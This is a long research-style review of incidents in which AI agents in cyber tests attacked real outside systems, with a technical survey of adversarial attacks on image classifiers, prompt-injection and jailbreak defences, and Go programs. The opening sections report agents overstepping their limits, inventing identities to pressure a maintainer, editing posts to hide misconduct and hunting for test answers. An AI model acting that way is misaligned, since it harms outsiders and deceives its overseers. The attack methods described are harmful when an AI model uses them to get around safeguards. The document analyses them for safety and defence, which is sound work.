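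The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and did not stop in any of them. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. It went on to publish a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

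OpenAI (2026) reported a very similar case in a test that Irregular ran on one of its models. This model also had false information that it was offline, and it broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of the fictional target.

The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

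According to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models, AISI's instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of bounds. The instructions did not explain how the agents could or could not use the open internet.

AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

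### Mistake, ambiguity or disregard

The incidents may resemble CoinRun. If every machine an agent could reach in training belonged to the exercise, "find the flag by any available route" and "find the flag inside the exercise" would have earned the same rewards. The two aims would have called for different actions only when the agent reached a stranger's server. This account of the training is conjecture, however. The incidents also count as goal misgeneralisation only if the agents had the wrong aim, and there are other possible explanations.

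One explanation is that the agents had an acceptable aim but a false belief. Anthropic favours this explanation for its own cases, which it describes as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The false statement about the internet makes this explanation plausible, as does the similar error by OpenAI's model in Irregular's tests. But if the false belief explained everything, the agents should have stopped when they learned the truth, and only the research model did.

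Anthropic's explanation is that Opus 4.7 assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but in its detailed account Anthropic reports such reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model knew the target was real and carried on, with no stated reason why it thought this was allowed.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. The year on a computer's clock is weak evidence of a simulation, and the model settled on the conclusion that let it continue, so its error was not quite an honest mistake. Anthropic published another assessment in September that added a fourth incident. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that this assessment contradicts the July explanation and treats the model's reasoning as biased. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the testing arrangements, since all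 four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner. Both could be right, because a badly built test can expose a bias that was already in the model.

A false belief explains less of the behavior in AISI's case, because the agents were deliberately given internet access. AISI is unsure when, or how fully, they understood that they were dealing with real people. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which one agent seems to have mistaken an unrelated software project for part of its task. When someone publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The edits look like knowing misconduct, but the agent might also have made them if it believed the maintainers were characters in an exercise.

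Ambiguous instructions explain more in this case. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, and some prompts contained errors that made the task seem impossible within its limits. Willison found the result unsurprising, given the open internet access and disabled filters. AISI does not think the errors fully explain what the agents did, because some behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. A human tester would also be expected to understand from a list of permitted networks that strangers' accounts are off limits.

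The reports best support the view that Anthropic's incidents began with a false belief and that AISI's were caused by loose instructions combined with persistence. The runs in which Opus 4.7 continued are the clearest sign of disregard for limits, but there are only four, all in the same test. A controlled experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same models the same task with a true statement about the internet and a full list of what was out of bounds. If agents still attacked outsiders, neither a false belief nor an ambiguous instruction could explain it. Anthropic expects that clear limits would probably have kept its models off the internet, but it has not reported such a test.

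The incidents give some support to the third premise, because some of them were corrected slowly. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April, but its review began only in late July, and the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of a security alert, but that was three days after the activity began. The evidence for the fourth premise is weak, since the worst reported damage was stolen credentials and access to a few hundred rows of one company's data.

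OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was different, because its agents broke through controls meant to keep them offline and looked for the answers to their test. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and out-of-bounds probing, and that both became more common as training went on. Distribution shift is therefore not a clear explanation, because the agents were repeating behaviour that had earned rewards before. OpenAI does think that a shared message board took the agents outside their usual training conditions, but the agents had improvised that board themselves, and no outside attacker had planted an input to make them fail.

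## Adversarial examples in image models

An outside attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Let x be the picture, stored as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The loss L is the quantity that training reduces. It is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. The attacker wants to raise it, and so looks for

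the change δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), with no value changed by more than ε.

If the model misclassifies x + δ, that picture is an adversarial example. The limit ε bounds S(x), the set of altered inputs in the definition of worst-case error. Most digital pictures have 256 brightness levels, so researchers write ε as a multiple of 1/255. They usually allow 8/255 for very small pictures and 4/255 for larger ones.

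Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, labelled a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After the researchers changed the photograph's pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest difference the file format could record, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

### How tiny changes add up

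The simplest classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by 0.01. He raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others. Each change moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all of them push the same way, so the score moves by

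10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, that is enough to turn a 62% "yes" into a 38% one.

Now suppose that chance decides whether each input goes up or down. Most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by

√10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

The aligned change affects the output a hundred times as much as a random one of the same size. In general, the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 388 for a typical ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 values. This is why a model can handle a grainy photograph and still fail on a change that nobody can see.

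A shift of 1.0 is a hundred standard deviations from what chance produces, so random testing would in practice never find one, but an attacker who knows the weights can immediately calculate how to cause it.

### Finding the change

Deep networks have no single list of weights to read off, but their gradient does a similar job. For each input value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. A computer obtains it with the same procedure that training uses to adjust the parameters. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

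δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attack with ε = 0.25 produces altered digits that people can still read easily. A network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The gradient changes as the picture changes, so one large step can miss better options. Projected gradient descent instead takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling any value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how thoroughly this method searches by starting it from 100,000 random points within the limit for each of five pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other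 gradient-based attack would do much better. Combinations of attacks have since done slightly better.

### Training against the worst change

Mądry and colleagues also turned the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for

the θ that minimises the average of [the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ].

For each batch of training pictures, the developer runs a short attack to find changes that raise the loss, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. If the loss were small for every allowed change, no allowed attack could succeed. In practice, the attack finds only an approximate worst case, and it adds computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a typical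 adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Training a network on random noise protects it against adversarial examples much less than training it on adversarial examples does. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images of digits with random changes of size ε and another on adversarial images of digits. The first network misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, and the second misclassified 17.9%.

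Most researchers compare defences on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and counts a picture as robustly classified only if all four fail. In the 2020 ranking from its *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of the normal pictures correctly and 0.00% of them under attack. Mądry and colleagues' original model scores 87.14% on normal pictures and 44.04% under attack.

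*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leading models in that ranking with the best ordinary ones. The leaders date from 2024, and the ranking contained no newer models when Bunzel took his figures in 2026.

| Pictures | Allowed change per value | Most robust model, normal pictures | Most robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, normal pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
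| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Even the best-defended ImageNet model therefore fails on nearly two pictures in five. It is also 12 points less accurate on normal pictures than the best ordinary model, partly because it uses a weaker design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust models were still less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A company that expects few attacks has little reason to accept so many extra mistakes on normal pictures.

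The scores under attack are also upper limits on robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four fail. Both leaders use a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adjusts a trained model to suppress small variations in its internal signals. That paper reports 78.2% for the CIFAR-10 leader under a 50-step version of projected gradient descent, three points higher than under AutoAttack. The ranking excludes defences that use randomness or give no usable gradient, because many of them only hide the gradient from the attacker.

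A perfect score on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures may be impossible, because some are so small and blurred that a permitted change can make a horse stop looking like one. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had defeated their best model and estimated that about 10% of all attacked pictures no longer fit their labels, which means people would score about 90%. The human test was small, but it suggests comparing the leading model's 75% with 90% rather than 100%.

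### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed them to linearity. They argued that developers choose networks whose outputs change almost linearly with their inputs because these are easier to train, and that this should make the networks vulnerable to the adding-up attack described above. The success of attacks that take a single step in a straight line supports this explanation. So does a test of a small network of another type, which responds strongly only to inputs near familiar examples. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%.

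The strict form of this account, in which the network's response is exactly linear, is wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces. The network's response also changed slope more often in the attack direction than in a random one. But thousands of small effects can still add up in a network whose response bends, as long as most of them keep moving the output in the same direction.

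Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different cause in their 2019 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain faint patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't use these patterns, but nothing in ordinary training discourages models from using them. They resemble the shortcuts in hospital X-rays, except that they may still predict the label in images from other sources.

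The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) slightly altered each picture in the CIFAR-10 training set until an ordinary model assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture with that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be altered until the model called it a cat, and then labelled "cat". Most of the labels therefore looked plainly wrong to a person. A new model trained only on these pictures got about 63% right on normal, correctly labelled photographs, where guessing would have given 10%. It can only have learned what cats look like from the tiny changes, so those changes must have contained real information about cats. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are meaningless glitches of one network.

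A shortage of data may explain why training does not find a more robust rule. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analysed a simple case with two classes, each a cloud of points around its own centre. One labelled example can be enough to classify new points accurately, but accuracy under attack requires a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

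Extra training data also helps on real pictures. In RobustBench's 2020 ranking, two models from the same paper had the same design, but the one trained on extra data scored 65.87% under attack and the other 57.14%. Bartoldson and colleagues later reached 74% with 300 million artificial pictures. But they also fitted curves to their results and predicted that robustness would level off near 90%, and that even with unlimited data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That would take 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 about 3,000 years, so more data is not a practical solution with present methods.

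Since 2025, several researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store information. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. ResNet-18, for instance, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 internal numbers, as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out. The reading for one feature therefore includes some interference from the others:

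reading = the feature's own activity + the sum of (other activity × overlap).

A normal picture activates few features at once, so the interference between them stays small. An attacker can activate a combination of features that never occurs in nature. Raising 100 unrelated features by 0.2 each, when each overlaps with the target feature by 0.05, raises the target's reading by 1.0 even though the target is absent from the picture. This would also explain why the changes look like noise to people.

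*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and ResNet-18 and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), Elimadi connects this with the account of Ilyas and colleagues. He argues that adversarial training makes a network drop its fragile features, which leaves fewer features to pack into the same space. On average, the features it dropped had interfered more with other features than the ones it kept.

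Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the full set of images that a network classifies as cats. They started from random noise, changed it until the network was at least 90% confident that it showed a cat, and counted the independent directions in which the resulting images varied. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and these images varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of one class vary in about 10 or 20. If the network's "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, then any picture of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

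Some of that figure may come from the method, since random noise already varies in every direction. The comparison across 18 networks is more convincing. Networks with smaller regions were more robust, but even the most robust accepted far more images than people would. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that a robust model sorts pictures as people do.

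Theorists have proved that even a perfect classifier must have adversarial examples if the pictures in each class are spread widely enough over the space of possible pictures. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) cites both this result and another showing that adversarial examples are not inevitable if each class is concentrated in a small enough region. The low count for real photographs suggests that natural pictures are concentrated in this way, as does people's resistance to adversarial changes. The weakness would then come from how developers train networks rather than from vision itself.

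These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment shows that at least some adversarial changes carry real information about the target class, so interference between unrelated features cannot fully explain the weakness. But they don't explain how a network stores its fragile features, and superposition might. All of the accounts treat the weakness as a normal result of ordinary training, which strongly supports the premise that deployed systems have inputs on which they fail badly.

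### Why one model's examples work on another

The gradient attacks need the model's parameters, which a company may keep secret. An attacker without them can often succeed by training a substitute model, attacking it, and using the resulting images on the real target.

An adversarial image made using one model can fool another for two reasons. First, Goodfellow and colleagues found that errors fill broad, continuous regions, so a change only has to point roughly along the target model's gradient. Second, models trained for the same task tend to have similar gradients because they learn similar rules from similar data. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues describe are in the images themselves, so separately trained models can all learn them.

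Different models also often make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial digits with a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Averaging the answers of twelve networks hardly helped. The group's error rate was 91.1% on digits altered to fool all twelve networks and 87.9% on digits altered to fool just one. The twelve differed only in their random seeds, and more varied models might do better.

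Attacks transferred from another model are weaker than attacks made with access to the target's parameters. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks and 46% against attackers who had its parameters. Keeping parameters secret therefore makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. Transfer supports the premise that attackers can easily find inputs that make a model fail, and it means that one image might fool many systems at once.

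### Guarantees from random noise

Testing can only show that known attacks fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter offered a mathematical guarantee in their 2019 paper *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g. To classify a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds different random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer.

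Suppose f answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker shifts the picture by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Most of the old and new clouds overlap, so the share of "cat" answers cannot fall very far. In the worst case it falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. "Cat" keeps its majority as long as that is above one half, which means as long as

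r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, the guaranteed distance is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. No attack within that distance can change the answer, whatever the attacker knows. The computer estimates p from a sample, so a certificate can be wrong, and Cohen and colleagues set the chance of this at 0.1%. They used 100,000 noisy copies per picture, far too many for a car that must react in a fraction of a second.

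Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The method classified 49% of ImageNet pictures correctly and guaranteed those classifications against any change up to a distance of 0.5. If an attacker spreads a change of that size evenly over the picture, each value moves by about a third of one brightness level. The RobustBench limit for ImageNet allows a change of 4/255 in every value, which is a distance about twelve times as large.

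The certificate means only that nearby pictures will get the same answer, so a misclassified picture can have one too. It doesn't cover fog, a new camera or a visible object that someone adds to the scene. For example, a sticker that covers a twentieth of an ImageNet picture and changes the values under it by one half moves the picture by a distance of about 43.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tested such an attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, aiming to make a classifier label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. A camera never records a sign the same way twice, so they calculated a pattern that would work across many photographs from different distances and angles.

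The researchers had trained the classifier, a small network, on 17 kinds of American road sign, and they had full access to it. In stationary tests from up to 40 feet away, it mislabeled the sign every time. When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, the classifier gave the speed-limit label in 84.8% of the frames they tested.

So adversarial changes can survive printing, distance and movement. But the classifier received only pictures of the sign, and it didn't control anything. A self-driving car must first find the sign in a wide view, and it may also have a map that marks the junction. The experiment supports the premises about failure and about the effort needed to find it, but it doesn't show that a car would have driven through the junction or that nobody would have noticed the stickers.

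### Whether real attackers would bother

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, object that someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction could more easily knock down the stop sign. They looked for real situations in which an attacker's changes would need to be invisible and found no convincing example. A spammer or forger can choose the starting content and usually alter it freely, as long as it still serves its purpose. In their view, most work on defences had studied an abstract game with little connection to security.

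*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined real phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial image-based detector. The criminals had used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, and there was no sign that they had computed gradients.

This is a good objection to treating a RobustBench score as a measure of security, but it gives little reason to think that systems are safe. If criminals can get past a detector by blurring a logo, then inputs that make a model fail are even easier to find than the gradient attacks suggest.

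Defenders of the research reply that small, bounded changes are the easiest version of the problem, because everyone knows the rules, the attacker has little room, and anyone can check the result. Bartoldson and colleagues call the problem simple, long-studied and still unsolved, and they take the failure on a dataset as basic as CIFAR-10 as a worrying sign for much larger models. This argument has some logic, because an attacker who may make any change may also make a tiny one, so a model that fails under the narrow rules also fails under wider ones. This reasoning fails only where the real attacker cannot control fine detail, for example because a website compresses every picture he uploads.

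A model that resists tiny changes to an image may be no better against larger, natural ones, and it can be worse. Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench*, a copy of the project's documentation, describes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption, but a carmaker that chose one of those three models for its resistance to tiny changes would have a model that was much worse in fog.

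## Whether defences and greater capability make systems robust

If a model fails under attack, its developer can add a defence or hope that the next, more capable model will resist the same attacks. Researchers have published many defences, often with tests in which hardly any attack succeeded. If those results held against real attackers, the argument's second premise, that attackers can find failing inputs with the resources they have, would be false for any well-defended system. If robustness improved with capability, the premise would eventually become false even if nobody worked on defences.

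### Why a test with fixed attacks overstates robustness

Suppose a developer collects 500 prompts that once broke a chatbot, trains a filter on 400 of them and tests it on the other 100. The filter blocks all 100, so the attack success rate is 0%, which is a fair estimate for further prompts from the same collection. But an attacker whose prompt is blocked will rewrite it until a version gets through. If each rewrite has an independent 2% chance of success, the attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 rewrites (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95).

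A static test uses a list of attacks fixed in advance, while an adaptive test uses attacks designed against the particular defence or adjusted to its responses. A defence often scores much better on static tests, because its developer knew of those attacks, or similar ones, while building it.

One type of defence for image models rounds every pixel value before the network reads it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. The network is hardly any safer, because an attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding were absent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven hid the gradient, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences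 in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). The developers of those defences had tried to test them with attacks tailored to each one, but the tests were too weak.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that language model researchers have forgotten this lesson. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

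Some of the defences add wording to the model's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Others train the model on examples of attacks, or use a separate detector to screen its input. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the material it read must have caused them.

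The team tested seven of the defences on the same 80 office and travel tasks, using several underlying models. For two of those models, the table shows the share of tasks on which a hidden instruction succeeded, first with one fixed attack text and then with an adaptive search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
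| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive search succeeded on three tasks in four, but the fixed attack never worked, even without a defence. A developer who tested only with the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no defence. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

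The defences that rely on training did no better. The developers of MetaSecAlign had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every harmful request in the test. According to Nasr and colleagues, training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect a model against new ones. They expect better results from training that keeps generating new attacks against the model as it learns, as adversarial training does for images.

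A later paper, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), gives this some support. It describes training a model against an attacker model that learns at the same time. PAIR, a standard attack in which another model rewrites the prompt after each refusal, succeeded on 45.0% of harmful requests before this training and 7.2% afterwards. The success rate of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradient, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. These are large improvements, but the defence's developers ran the tests themselves and used general-purpose attacks, not ones designed to break this defence.

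### What the attackers had, and what a deployed service has

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions. The adaptive search could make up to 800 queries per task. A language model proposed new attack texts eight at a time, with access to the target's responses to earlier ones. When the defence was a detector, the attacker also had access to its confidence score. Another attack used reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. The gradient attack, which the team used on only one defence, needed the model's parameters.

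The team also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 tasks that both people and the adaptive search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. This 100% success rate for people combines the results of all participants. The best person who tried all 29 tasks succeeded on 75%, only slightly more than the search.

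The paper's stated aim was to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A company that runs a model on its own servers can count suspicious attempts, close accounts and block an attack once it has seen it. The experiments included none of these measures. Successful searches needed a median of 13 to 46 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and 38 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini. If a company closed an account after ten suspicious attempts, an attacker who needed 14 attempts would have to open two accounts, and one who needed 110 would have to open eleven.

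Such a rule would help only if failed attempts looked suspicious, but many of the successful texts in these experiments read like ordinary office notes. An attacker could also practise on a private copy of a published defence and make only the last few attempts where the company could see them. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on any one of these defences, but they don't measure how often an attack on a monitored service would succeed. Even the weak detectors may stop careless attackers, as the authors acknowledge.

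In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object to success rates more generally, because a model broken on the first attempt and one broken on the tenth both score 100%. They instead measure how much computation an attack needs, as cryptographers do for a cipher. Someone who wants money has no reason to use an attack that costs more than it earns, but a hostile state might still use it.

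Nasr and colleagues also left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Their attack would have failed on most of the tasks, because hidden text cannot change a plan that already exists. Several of the authors had helped develop CaMeL, the best-known of these defences, so they had an interest in its reputation, but a separate test supports their view of it. *AutoDojo* (2026) re-runs its attack against whatever defence is in place, and the most robust defences it found were CaMeL and ROPE. Both restrict where the details of an action, such as the address on an email, may come from, and neither depends on recognising malicious text. The drawback is that agents with fixed plans can do fewer kinds of task.

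The paper's authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell models, and of HackAPrompt, which runs attack competitions. HackAPrompt benefits from a finding that people remain better attackers than programs. But Google's researchers also helped report that Model Armor, a Google product, failed.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The clearest test of whether great skill brings robustness comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a free program that plays better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations. Players measure the depth of this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines.

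Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its defeats. When the attacking program searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it needed access to the network but not the ability to change it. Training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacking program won more than 99% of games when KataGo didn't search, and more than 97% when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

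The attacking program plays badly. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The program beats KataGo by leading it into a particular blunder. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it so that it touches no empty points. The program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

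People can copy this strategy because it is a simple plan that takes many moves to carry out and needs no exact calculation. Wang and colleagues report that human experts who had studied it could consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Copying the plan still takes a skilled player, who must keep the rest of the board under control while the ring forms, though press accounts often credited amateurs. A different attack, which offers KataGo a gift of stones, is hard for people to learn and requires more precision the deeper KataGo searches.

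More search did not stop the attack on KataGo. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the attacking program, using 600 visits, still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million. The extra search probably helped so little because KataGo uses the same network to evaluate the positions it searches, and that network misjudges the ring in all of them.

Other strong programs share KataGo's weakness, but the attacking program beat them far less often. Wang gives a rate of 3.5% in a forum discussion. He argues that even this shows a flaw, since a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's best human would rank among the top 250. His colleague Kellin Pelrine also used the ring strategy by hand to beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, when it was searching 100,000 visits.

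### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The researchers then retrained their attacking program against the updated version from December 2023. The retrained program won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 27% when KataGo used 65,536, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested such repairs more systematically. They considered Go a favourable case because the programs are extremely strong, the task is narrow and the game is already played against an opponent. Their defences were training on hand-built positions, repeated adversarial training and a different type of neural network. They report that none of these withstood an attacking program trained specifically against it.

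In each round of the repeated training, the team trained an attacking program to beat the current version of KataGo, then trained KataGo to resist it. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that after nine rounds KataGo resisted every earlier attacking program, including the original one. A newly trained attacking program still won 42% of games, even though KataGo was using 65,536 search visits per move.

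These win rates are well below the original 97%, so the repairs did some good. The researchers also found that any fixed attack was quick and easy to defend against, and they hope this can lead to a working defence. If a developer could find and fix each new attack faster than attackers could produce one, the program might be safe in practice without being robust in theory, but the nine rounds did not get that far.

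The Go example supports the premise that skilled systems have inputs on which they fail badly, and shows why more skill need not remove those failures. A program that trains by playing itself becomes very good at the positions that arise in those games. Good players rarely build the ring position, so KataGo had little chance to learn about it. But the attacking program could play any legal move with no penalty for failed attempts, and a lost game harms nobody. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an attack would fare where failed attempts carry a penalty or somebody is watching.

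### Size, skill and reasoning in language models

A more capable language model might be better at recognising that a request is a trick, but it might also be easier to trick, because it can follow instructions in a code or a rare language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares the scores of models from several companies on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. A straight line fitted to the results accounts for under 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

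AISI sells no models, though it works closely with the companies that do. The figure has two weaknesses. The attacks were a fixed selection, so the comparison is a static test, and some models may have looked robust only because nobody had designed those attacks for them. The companies also put different amounts of work into safety, and those differences could hide a small benefit from greater capability.

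In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) ran an adaptive attack, TEMPEST, on ten models with 100 harmful requests each. TEMPEST holds several conversations with the target at once, drops those that make no progress and changes its approach according to how the model resists. It succeeded on at least 96% of requests against six of the models. The rank correlation between a model's size and the attack's success was only −0.12, far from statistically significant. The attack succeeded on every request against both the smallest model, with 12 billion parameters, and one with 675 billion.

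The study's ten models come from eight companies and differ in much besides size, so a better comparison is between two OpenAI models from the same family, with 21 and 117 billion parameters. The attack succeeded on 78% of requests against the smaller model and 73% against the larger. With 100 requests each, a five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the effect of model size depends on the attack. They tested versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, allowing ten attempts per request. A gradient attack succeeded on 99% of requests against the smallest model and 73% against the largest. An attack that picks from ready-made templates, which requires neither access to the parameters nor much skill, fell only from 99% to 94%. The computation needed to reach 50% success rose 20-fold for the gradient attack. But the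 largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, and each query to it takes correspondingly more computation, so much of that rise may reflect the computation needed to run a larger model rather than greater resistance to attack.

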